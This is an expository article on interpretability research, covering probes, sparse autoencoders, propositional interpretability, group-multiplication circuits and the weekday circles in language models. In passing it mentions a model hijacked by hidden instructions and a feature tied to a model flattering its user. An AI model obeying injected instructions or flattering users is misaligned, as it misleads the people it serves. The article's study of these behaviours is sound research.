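# Translating the Representations of Neural Networks into Human Concepts

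## Vectors, propositions and what counts as a translation

Interpretability research explains what trained artificial intelligence systems do in terms people can understand. Most of these systems are neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. A network stores what it has learned as numbers, while people state what they know in words and sentences, so explaining a network involves translating numbers into language. Researchers have produced such translations for networks that do arithmetic, play board games and write English, but they disagree about how much the translations establish.

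### Activations, layers and features

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to the next layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights over millions or billions of examples until the network does its task well. After training, the weights stay fixed, but the numbers passed between layers change with every input. An activation is the list of numbers, or vector, that the network computes at one layer for one input. In a large language model (a network that writes text by predicting the next word or piece of a word), this vector can have ten thousand entries. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls these vectors opaque to a human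 reader.

Most current language models are transformers, a design in which every layer adds its result to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write this out as a sum. In simplified form, the vector after layer ℓ is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ),

where a(ℓ) brings in information from other words in the text and m(ℓ) transforms what is already present at that word. Adding vectors is therefore something the network does at every step, which gives researchers a reason to look for content in sums.

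A feature is a component of an activation that stands for one property of the input, for instance that the text mentions a car or that a noun is plural. A small invented example shows how features can add up. Suppose a layer has only two neurons. Let the direction (0.8, −0.6) stand for "car" and the direction (0.6, 0.8) for "plural". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. A text about one car produces the "car" direction at strength 5, which is (4, −3). A text about several cars produces the same vector plus the "plural" direction at strength 5:

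(4, −3) + (3, 4) = (7, 1).

We can measure how plural an activation is by multiplying each of its entries by the matching entry of the "plural" direction and adding the results. For "cars" this gives 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5, and for "car" it gives 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0. The property "plural" corresponds to a direction that combines both neurons, not to either neuron alone.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, real networks represent concepts as directions in activation space and combine them by addition. An activation h(x) for input x is then roughly a sum Σ αᵢφᵢ, where each φᵢ is a fixed direction and each αᵢ is the strength of the corresponding feature for that input. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept takes this form, from a weaker one, in which only some do. The weaker version has good support, because simple linear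 readouts succeed across many models and adding a single direction to an activation can change behaviour in a targeted way. The evidence against the strong version includes features that occupy several dimensions at once and computations that depend on non-linear steps. Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions. Suppose the network also represents "apple" with the direction (0, 1). One apple at strength 5 is then (0, 5), and the plural readout returns 0.8 × 5 = 4, almost as high as for a true plural. Addition still works, since adding (3, 4) gives (3, 9) for "apples" and raises the readout by exactly 5, as it did for cars. But someone who set the cut-off for "plural" at 2.5 after looking only at cars would mistake one apple for several. The problem shrinks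 in a space of thousands of dimensions, which has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis says that networks use this room to encode far more features than they have dimensions. This would explain why a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, like the neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

For several years this was the standard account, and it led many researchers to give up on reading individual neurons. Work from 2026 has reopened the question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the learned features meant to replace them. In October, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the classic evidence. Almost no neurons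 in the last layer of that early image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Cammarata offers the general conclusion as a working hypothesis. A companion study of language models, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports it, finding that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.

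*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) suggests that neurons seem to mix unrelated concepts partly because they are judged by what makes them fire, without considering what they contribute to the output. One neuron in an open model from Meta fires on both a prompt about password cracking and one about the Gospels, and in both cases it adds the name "John" (for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist). In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. It is therefore unsettled whether the neuron or the direction is the natural unit for a translation, and superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

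### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a labelled property from activations. It is usually a weighted sum with a cut-off, like the plural readout above. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses grammatical number as an example. Researchers run a language model on many sentences, record the activations at one layer, and label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural. They fit the probe to some of the sentences and measure its accuracy on the rest. High accuracy shows that the activations carry information about grammatical number, but not that the model uses it, because a network can hold information that doesn't affect its output.

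For that, researchers need to intervene, which means deliberately changing an activation and observing what the network then does. In the two-neuron example, they could subtract (3, 4) from the activation for "cars" and check whether the network now continues with "is" instead of "are". Lasri and colleagues (2022) did the equivalent in a real model by erasing the information about grammatical number, and the model got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. Millière and Buckner add a check on mistakes. Suppose the model gives a singular subject a plural verb. If the probe also classifies the activation as plural, and pushing the activation towards "singular" corrects the verb, that is evidence that the activation misrepresented the sentence. Philosophers care about misrepresentation because a state that can never be wrong may have effects but doesn't represent anything.

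In a well-known experiment that combines the two tools, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network only on lists of moves from Othello, a game played with black and white discs. Probes could still read the position of the discs from the network's activations. When the researchers altered an activation to "flip" one square, the network's next move changed to fit the altered board. Later work found that the network seems to keep track of the board using many local and sometimes conflicting rules of thumb rather than a single consistent procedure. The translation into board positions is still fairly accurate, but it reveals little about how the network arrives at them.

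Unlike a probe, which can find only what someone thought to label, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a network with one very wide middle layer, and researchers train it to copy activations from its input to its output while keeping nearly all the middle units at zero for any given activation. In the common version, training balances a penalty for copying errors against a penalty for total activity in the middle layer. Each middle unit ends up with its own direction, and the autoencoder approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from this large dictionary.

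With a dictionary that contains "car", "plural" and "apple" from the example, the activation (7, 1) equals both 5 × car + 5 × plural and 8.75 × car + 6.25 × apple. The penalty on activity favours the first sum, which is correct, because its strengths total 10 rather than the second sum's 15. An ideal autoencoder would likewise rewrite (0, 5) as 5 × apple, with no "plural", and so avoid the plural readout's mistake.

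Templeton and colleagues (2024), at the AI company Anthropic, applied the method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The philosopher David Chalmers reviews their findings in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Their largest dictionary had 34 million items, of which roughly a hundred were active at a time. One item responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. The dictionary was incomplete, with items for only a little over half of London's boroughs. Its items could also be imprecise, since other bridges sometimes activated the Golden Gate item. The researchers used Claude to judge what the items meant, which Chalmers finds somewhat questionable. Barez and colleagues warn more generally that many items found this way may have no causal role in the network.

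### Algebraic and propositional representation

"Algebraic rather than propositional" is not an established term. Here, a representation is algebraic if its content lies in how vectors behave under operations such as addition, rotation and binding (which ties vectors together, for example the vector for a role and the vector for whoever fills it). The vector (3, 4) from the example is algebraic because it represents "plural" only through the effect of adding it, which turns "car" into "cars" and "apple" into "apples".

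A representation is propositional if it has discrete parts that together state something true or false, as a sentence does. "Rotterdam is north of Brussels" is true, but swapping the names makes it false. The sum of the vectors for Rotterdam, "north of" and Brussels is the same in any order, so it cannot distinguish the two sentences. Binding each name to its role can distinguish them, and networks have ways of doing this.

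The two kinds of representation therefore need not exclude each other. A set of vectors may carry propositions if the operations on them preserve who did what to whom. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either fail to capture this regularity or capture it by implementing an ordinary symbolic system. They were attacking networks as theories of the mind, but under the second option a network could hold propositions. Millière and Buckner read recent experiments as evidence that transformers do compute over vectors with a hidden compositional structure. Whether that structure amounts to a language-like system of thought is still disputed.

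### Why finding concepts may not be enough

Most interpretability research looks for concepts. Chalmers argues that this leaves out what people most need to know, which is the propositions those concepts form. If a readout shows that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The list of active concepts is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which proposition the system represents.

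On this argument, even knowing which proposition a system represents is not enough. A system might represent that an earthquake has struck because its model of the world includes one, or because an earthquake is its goal. Philosophers call stances towards a proposition, such as belief and desire, propositional attitudes. People explain each other's conduct almost entirely in these terms, saying, for example, that she took the umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Chalmers proposes explaining AI systems in the same way, an approach he calls propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is thought logging, his term for keeping a running record of a system's important attitudes. His sample log for a chess program lists the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

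The proposal does not require machines to have minds or internal sentences. Chalmers allows for "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat has, since it represents that the room is at 60 degrees and aims for 70. He also includes representations that can be true or false without having the form of a sentence, such as a mouse's mental map of its surroundings.

Existing tools supply only fragments of such a log, as Chalmers acknowledges. Researchers have edited a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advises visitors to fly there. But the edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the tower's name, so the edit changed something narrower than a belief. With ordinary probes, researchers have to train a new one for every proposition. Sparse autoencoders produce lists of features, not all of which are concepts. A feature that is active whenever the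 model flatters its user may mark a habit, since a model can flatter without having the concept of flattery.

The closest approach so far to decoding whole statements comes from Feng and colleagues, in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Their probes pick out items such as names and occupations from the activations, check which of them the model has linked, and assemble the results into statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). Although the researchers trained the probes on simple English templates, the probes also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They stayed accurate in three situations where the model's own answers misreported the text, including one where hidden instructions hijacked the model. The method is a success, but someone must still decide in advance which kinds of statement to look for.

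Critics and sympathisers have raised several difficulties, the most damaging of which is experimental. Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) tested probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. Millière and Buckner report that the probes did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that correlated with truth in the training sentences, perhaps the form of a plain positive sentence from an encyclopaedia. In related work, Levinstein and Herrmann set out four conditions for calling an internal state a belief: it should track the truth, be consistent with other such states, be decodable by the same method across topics, and guide what the model says. They found that current methods do not meet this standard.

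Goals are even harder to identify than beliefs. Researchers can train a probe for belief-like states using a small world whose facts they know, such as an Othello board, but they have no comparable record of a network's goals. Chalmers concedes this, and also that a complete log of a network's attitudes would be infinite, because whoever believes p is arguably disposed to believe "p or q" for every q. He suggests logging only the attitudes that are active, or only the most significant ones. Both suggestions are sensible, but the second requires a measure of significance that has yet to be worked out.

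Another objection is that belief and desire are crude notions from everyday psychology and may be the wrong ones for machines. Chalmers replies that researchers can refine them, and that AI systems are hard to explain without something close to goals and models of the world. Many philosophers also think that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. If so, activations alone would not determine what a network represents. Chalmers answers that a description such as "the clear liquid around here" will usually work as well as "water".

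Despite these difficulties, the original argument is right that a list of concepts leaves out the difference between a warning and a plan. The difficulties show that nobody yet has a general way to recover that difference from activations.

### Human concepts and machine concepts

So far, translation has meant turning vectors into words and propositions. In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, the cognitive scientists Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) question whether human concepts are so different from vectors. They argue that a concept such as "accordion" or "seven" is best understood as a point in a space of perhaps thousands or millions of dimensions.

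Part of their evidence is about similarity. The psychologist Roger Shepard developed a way of placing items in a space so that distances match people's judgements of how alike the items are. Given judgements about pairs of colours, the method recovers the colour wheel. Distance also captures the fact that people accept "a robin is a bird" faster than "a goose is a bird", if the vector for "robin" lies closer to the one for "bird". Analogies can work by arithmetic. If A is to B as C is to x, then

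x = C + B − A.

With the numbers from the earlier example, "car" is to "cars" as "apple" is to (0, 5) + (7, 1) − (4, −3) = (3, 9), the vector for "apples". Language models of the 2010s showed this pattern with real words. The formula is a rough guide, and Piantadosi and colleagues cite work in which other geometric models fit human analogies better.

Their account of meaning bears on the definition of "algebraic". Most computer processors have no built-in fractions, so programmers store a/b as a pair of whole numbers (a, b) and add two pairs by the rule (a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd). The number a is the numerator only because of how the rules use it. On this view, concept vectors likewise get their meaning from their relations to other vectors and from what the mind does with them. The authors present vectors as a way to unite the rival accounts, including older theories on which thought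 resembles a language, and they point to methods that encode trees, logic and whole programming languages in vectors.

If Piantadosi and colleagues are right, the gap between networks and people is narrower than it looks, because people would hold concepts as vectors and use sentences to exchange them. The two vector spaces could still differ a great deal, since the theory is about format and leaves open whether a given network draws the same distinctions as a person. Piantadosi and colleagues do not claim that any existing vector model of human concepts is correct.

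Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pictures the concepts that people have and the concepts that a machine has as two overlapping sets. Translating a concept in the overlap means finding the right existing word, but there may be no word for a concept that only the machine has. Barez and colleagues define "concept" broadly, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can recognise across contexts, whether or not it has a natural human description. They observe that most research focuses on concepts people readily understand, and that the machine's other concepts are underexplored.

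When a sparse autoencoder produces an item that nobody can label, the item may be a machine concept with no human counterpart or a by-product of the autoencoder. A missing concept is just as ambiguous. Some London boroughs have no item of their own, and they may be absent from the model or only from the autoencoder's dictionary. Telling these cases apart requires some standard for a good translation.

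### Four tests for a translation

A translation map is any function from activations to human terms. It can be a linear readout, another network, or a written description. The four tests below are a way to compare such maps across very different cases. Most have precedents in the work described above, but they are not a published standard.

1. The translation predicts correctly on new inputs. Researchers fix the map first and then try it on material that played no part in building it, preferably material of a different kind. The propositional probes passed a version of this test when they worked on stories and in Spanish. The truth probes failed it on negations.

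2. Interventions guided by the translation work. If a direction means "plural", then removing it should change the verb and leave most other things as they were. A success here is strong evidence that the network uses the feature, but it does not show that the translation is complete. As Barez and colleagues point out, a direction that makes a model refuse requests may be only one of several ways in which the model represents refusal.

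3. The map does not do the work itself. The list of moves in an Othello game determines the board, so a powerful enough map could compute the board from any activation that merely stored the moves. Its success would then reflect the map's abilities and not the network's. Millière and Buckner note that correspondences between two structures are everywhere and easy to find, and there is a proof that an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm to any network. A simple map is therefore better evidence than a complicated one. It also helps to try the same map on an untrained network, where it ought to fail.

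4. A person can use the result. A faithful translation that runs to a million entries may leave its reader no better off. Use can mean foreseeing a failure, correcting a fault, making a better decision or learning something new. This requirement has gained weight in practice: Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to decompose models completely, now gives priority to work that can help with safety within about 18 months. A translation can also pass this test and fail the others, since people may find a wrong explanation helpful for a while.

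## Networks that learn group multiplication

Researchers often train small networks on arithmetic because they can compare what they find inside with a complete mathematical description of the task. In the best-studied case, a network learns to add numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. Its representation is algebraic, since it stores numbers as rotations and adds them by combining the rotations. Two teams disagreed about how to translate the same type of network, trained on more complicated operations of this kind.

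### Groups and matrices

A group is a set of elements with a rule that combines any two of them into another element of the set. The placement of brackets must not affect the result, one element (the identity) must leave all others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The whole numbers 0 to 6 form a group under addition modulo 7, in which we keep only the remainder after dividing by 7. In this group, 3 + 5 = 1, the identity is 0, and the inverse of 3 is 4. The rearrangements of five cards form a larger group called S₅, which has 120 elements. We combine two rearrangements by carrying out one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order can change the result.

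A matrix representation of a group assigns a square table of numbers, ρ(a), to every element a, in such a way that multiplying tables matches combining elements:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab).

For addition modulo 7, we can assign to each number k the matrix that rotates the plane by k sevenths of a full turn. Rotating by three sevenths and then by five sevenths has the same effect as rotating by one seventh, just as 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7. A matrix representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones, and every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations. The two that matter most for S₅ are the "sign" representation, which assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others, and the "standard" representation, which uses 4 × 4 matrices.

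### Addition modulo 113

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all the training sums right but still failed on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

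The trained network adds a and b in four steps. It uses a few whole numbers k, called frequencies, each of which sets an angle w = 2πk/113.

1. The network looks up the cosine and sine of wa and wb. This places each number at a point on a circle.
2. It multiplies these values to obtain the angle of the sum:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
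3. It gives every candidate answer c the score
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
   The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.
4. It adds up the scores from all the frequencies.

We can follow the steps by hand for 3 + 5 modulo 7. With k = 1, the angle w is about 51.4°. The number 3 sits at 154.3°, where the cosine and sine are −0.901 and 0.434, and 5 sits at 257.1°, where they are −0.223 and −0.975. The cosine of the sum is then

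(−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.62,

and the sine comes to 0.78 in the same way. These are the coordinates of the point at 51.4°, which is where the number 1 sits. The candidates receive the following scores.

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
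| Sum of both | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, but 0 and 2 score only 0.38 lower. With k = 2, the numbers go round the circle twice as fast, so 0 and 2 score badly and the closest wrong answers are 4 and 5. Adding the two rows widens the right answer's lead to 1.60. Modulo 113, a single frequency would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.998, so using several helps the network much more. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

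The evidence for this algorithm is unusually complete. The map from the neurons to the final scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along these directions, the predicted cosines and sines of w(a+b) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. A weighted sum of the activations was enough to recover these cosines and sines. A weighted sum cannot do the multiplication in step 2, so it could not have produced them from activations that only stored a and b separately. The network itself, rather than the translation map, must therefore have done the multiplication. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the loss (the error that training reduces) much worse, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70%. Individual neurons were also easy to interpret, since a single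 frequency accounted for most of the activity in 433 of the 512.

The translation also explained the delay in learning. Nanda and colleagues returned to earlier stages of training and measured how well the network performed using only the five frequencies, and how well it performed on its training examples without them. The network memorised its training examples during the first 1,400 passes. It built the circular mechanism over the next 8,000, although its performance on unseen sums hardly changed. That performance jumped only when a training penalty on large weights made the network lose what it had memorised. Barez and colleagues regard grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have most fully shown how a translation can track learning. However, researchers must decode the finished network before they know what to measure, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the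 jump would come.

### From addition to any finite group

Circles suit addition, and language models also arrange the days of the week in one, but most groups need larger matrices. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, recognised the algorithm for modulo 113 as a special case of a procedure that works for every finite group:

1. Map the inputs a and b to the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
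2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each candidate c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and the trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal.

The trace is largest when the matrix is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. For a rotation by an angle θ, the trace is 2cos θ, so the procedure produces the same cosine scores used for addition. Some matrix representations assign the same matrix to several elements, so those elements get the same score. The sign representation only narrows the possibilities to 60 of the 120 rearrangements in S₅, so a network needs at least one other representation to identify the answer.

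Chughtai and colleagues tested the account on a network with one hidden layer trained on S₅. The traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its output scores, and discarding the remainder lowered the loss by 70%. The tables that convert inputs into vectors used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, one for the sign representation and sixteen for the entries of the standard representation's four-by-four matrix. The researchers recovered the matrices ρ(ab) themselves from the hidden layer, with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸ for the standard representation. When they deleted the standard ρ(ab) component, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

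The evidence was weakest for the multiplication in step 2. The ρ(ab) component made up only 11% of the variance of the neurons assigned to the standard representation, and most of the rest reflected a and b separately. Removing everything except the ρ(ab) component did no harm, so the rest was apparently unnecessary. But Chughtai and colleagues did not work out how the neurons multiply four-by-four matrices when each neuron can only add its inputs and replace negative totals with zero (a function called ReLU).

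They also trained networks of two designs on seven groups and found that the procedure described all of them. But 50 networks that learned S₅ from different random starting weights did not all use the same matrix representations. Most relied on two, and some on more. Someone who has translated one of these networks therefore knows what kinds of parts to expect in another, but not which specific parts it will contain.

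### A rival translation into cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same task with the same network design and reached a different conclusion. Their account depends on subgroups, which are smaller groups inside a group. In addition modulo 6, the numbers 0 and 3 form a subgroup, because adding them to each other always gives 0 or 3. Adding 1 to both gives {1, 4}, and adding 2 gives {2, 5}. These two sets and {0, 3} itself are the subgroup's cosets, and they sort the six numbers into classes of equal size. In S₅, the rearrangements that keep the card in place 1 fixed form a subgroup with 24 elements. Its cosets sort the 120 rearrangements into five classes by which card ends up in place 1.

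Stander and colleagues found that neurons sort rearrangements in this way. One of their examples tests whether two rearrangements, carried out in turn, move the card in place 5 to place 1. Suppose that the earlier rearrangement moves the card from place 5 to place j, and that the later one moves whatever is in place k to place 1. The test succeeds exactly when j = k. The neuron's weights contribute 2j − 6 for the earlier rearrangement and 6 − 2k for the later one, so its total input is

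(2j − 6) + (6 − 2k) = 2(j − k).

If j and k are equal, the total is zero and the neuron outputs zero. If j = 4 and k = 2, the total is 4 and the neuron is active. If j = 2 and k = 4, the total is −4, which ReLU turns into zero, so this neuron alone would not detect the difference. A second neuron with the opposite weights does. There are 25 such tests, one for each combination of card and place, and their results identify any rearrangement of five cards. On this account, the network finds the product by ruling out candidates and never multiplies a matrix larger than a single number.

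The team trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, the group of rearrangements of six cards. For each neuron, they searched every subgroup (S₅ has 156) for the one whose cosets best explained its activity. In more than 99% of neurons, activity varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and in most of those it hardly varied within them at all. Deleting the neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. As predicted, reversing the sign of one input's contributions reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both left it at 100%. When the researchers replaced ReLU with the absolute value, the networks' loss fell. The coset account explains this, because one absolute-value neuron replaces a ReLU neuron and its partner. They saw nothing in the matrix-based account that would have predicted the fall.

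The output scores do correlate with the traces that Chughtai and colleagues measured, but Stander and colleagues attributed this correlation to the network counting how many cosets the product shares with each candidate. They proved that such a count correlates with the traces under suitable conditions. They could not find the look-up tables of matrices or the matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers.

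### Reconciling the two accounts

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. The standard matrices of S₅ act on a four-dimensional space that contains five evenly spaced vectors, and each matrix rearranges these five, much as turning a tetrahedron rearranges its corners. A neuron's weights give the position, along a single line, to which each matrix moves one of the vectors. The values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 in the card example can be read as the positions of the five vectors along such a line.

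This explains both teams' observations. The neuron is constant on cosets because all rearrangements that send a vector to the same place produce the same value. Its weights are also built from the entries of one matrix representation, because the vectors move according to that representation. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have the new form exactly when they have both of these properties. The two teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not shown precisely how the neurons combine.

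The new account also explains a difference that Chughtai and colleagues had left unexplained. S₅ has two irreducible representations with four-by-four matrices, and networks learn the standard one far more often than the other. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set. The standard representation needs at least five vectors, and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons.

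To verify their account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that calculates, from a network's weights, a minimum accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. Running all 14,400 pairs of inputs gives the exact accuracy, but a good explanation should allow a faster check. Across 100 networks trained on S₅, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but gave no guarantee for about half. In many of these failures, the network departed from the explanation, for example because it lacked some of the pairs the explanation describes. The coset account alone gave no guarantee for any network. A failed guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the method of proof may set the minimum too low, but a guarantee close to the true accuracy is hard to get by luck.

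Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but their results supported it less than they had seemed to. An intervention's result supports every translation that predicts it, so it helps to choose an intervention for which rival translations predict different results.

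The dispute is a warning for work on larger models because it arose under nearly ideal conditions. Both teams had small networks, every possible input and a task that mathematicians understand thoroughly. Neither relied on an unrestricted map, which can fit any algorithm to any network. They still arrived at two different simple translations of one type of network, each supported by successful interventions, and a third team then showed that both were partial descriptions of the same thing.

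A similar disagreement arose over modular addition. Some networks add the angles of the two numbers, as described above (the "clock"), while others average the two points on the circle (the "pizza"). Researchers treated these as different algorithms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both carry out one more general procedure, based on approximate cosets. A prime modulus such as 7 has no useful cosets, but the sets of answers with positive scores in the table above can replace them. The set for k = 1 is 0, 1 and 2, and the set for k = 2 is 1, 4 and 5. Only the right answer, 1, belongs to both. The number of frequencies needed to give the right answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, which matches what the team found in trained networks. The proof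 assumes that each neuron learns a wave of a single frequency, an assumption they tested on networks with up to four layers. That the same procedure covers all groups is still a conjecture.

### What training provably produces

All of these studies analyzed networks that were already trained, so they don't explain why training leads to matrix representations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) answers this question with a theorem that covers every finite group. It extends *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (February 2026), which covered only modular addition.

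At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a mixture of all the group's irreducible representations. He and colleagues proved that, with probability one, training drives each neuron towards a single representation (together with its mirror image, if it has one). Each neuron has three sets of weights, one for each input and one for the output. The part of one set that belongs to a given representation grows in proportion to the product of the matching parts in the other two, while the total size of each set stays fixed. A representation that is strong in all three sets therefore grows at the expense of the others. For groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, they showed that if the three sets start out aligned, the representation with the largest initial share is the one that remains. This helps explain why networks with different random starting weights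 learn different selections of representations.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The network has two layers, and its neurons square their input where the networks of the earlier studies used ReLU.
- It trains on the complete table of products, so there are no unseen examples and the theorem does not explain grokking.
- Training is a smooth flow in place of the usual separate steps, and it has two stages. The first adjusts the pattern of the weights and the second only their overall scale.
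- The output scores start out so small that a simpler formula can stand in for the true loss. The researchers proved that the two versions stay close over any fixed period if the initial scale is small enough, but the theorem describes where the simplified version ends up after unlimited time.

A network can give wrong answers even if each neuron learns a single matrix representation. He et al. proved correctness for very wide networks and groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, except groups with representations that are their own mirror image. Up to a constant, such a network gives a score of 2 to the right answer and 1 to each input combined with itself. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the answer 1 would score 2, while 6 (from 3 + 3) and 3 (from 5 + 5) would score 1. For other groups, the theorem assumes that the answers are correct, which they were in an experiment with a group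 of 21 elements.

The result favours the account based on matrices but does not settle the dispute. For S₅, it implies that each neuron's weights record how one vector moves along one line, as Wu and colleagues observed. It does not imply that the vector belongs to a small set that the matrices permute, and without such a set, cosets need not appear. The theorem also does not cover networks with ReLU, where researchers saw cosets.

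### Concepts that mathematicians already had

These translations succeeded largely because the networks used concepts that humans already had, so the researchers only had to recognise them. Nanda and colleagues saw repeating patterns in the weights and could describe them with the standard mathematics of waves. Stander and colleagues could check each neuron against every subgroup of S₅ because mathematicians had already catalogued those subgroups. Someone who lacked these concepts could have recorded the same numbers without knowing what they represented.

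The translation is less complete when the known theory fits the task less well. Multiplication modulo 6 is not a group, because no multiple of 2 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 6, so 2 has no inverse. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) examined transformers trained on multiplication of this kind. The inputs divide into separate classes, each with its own local inverses, and within these classes the method of Chughtai and colleagues explained a substantial fraction, but not all, of what the network had learned. Very few tasks that people want AI to do have a theory as complete as that of finite groups. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) argues that making AI understandable will take new mathematics, and asks his colleagues, among other questions, what a learned concept is in algebraic terms.

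A network can also help mathematicians find new results within an existing theory. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) studied the task of putting expressions into a standard form in an infinite Coxeter group, a kind of group generated by reflections. An algorithm for this had been known since 1993, but the network's solution suggested two results that do not follow immediately from that algorithm. The researchers then proved both without the network's help.

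## How a circle of weekdays is cut into discrete features

Large language models contain circles much like those in the arithmetic networks, but these circles represent named things, such as days and months. Because a circle has infinitely many points and the week has only seven days, anyone translating the circle of weekdays into words must decide which points belong to which day, and whether the points in between mean anything.

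### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. A circle counts as one such feature because its two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, constrain each other, with squares that always add up to 1. Latitude and longitude do not count, because they can vary independently and each has its own direction. Dog breeds do not count either, since only one applies at a time.

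To find such features, the researchers grouped the dictionary items of sparse autoencoders by how similar their directions were, and plotted what each group could reconstruct. In both models, they found circles of days and months in calendar order. They then asked the models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekday questions right (of 49) | Month questions right (of 144) |
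|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has the circles but did about as well as guessing, so a circle in the activations does not guarantee that a model can use it.

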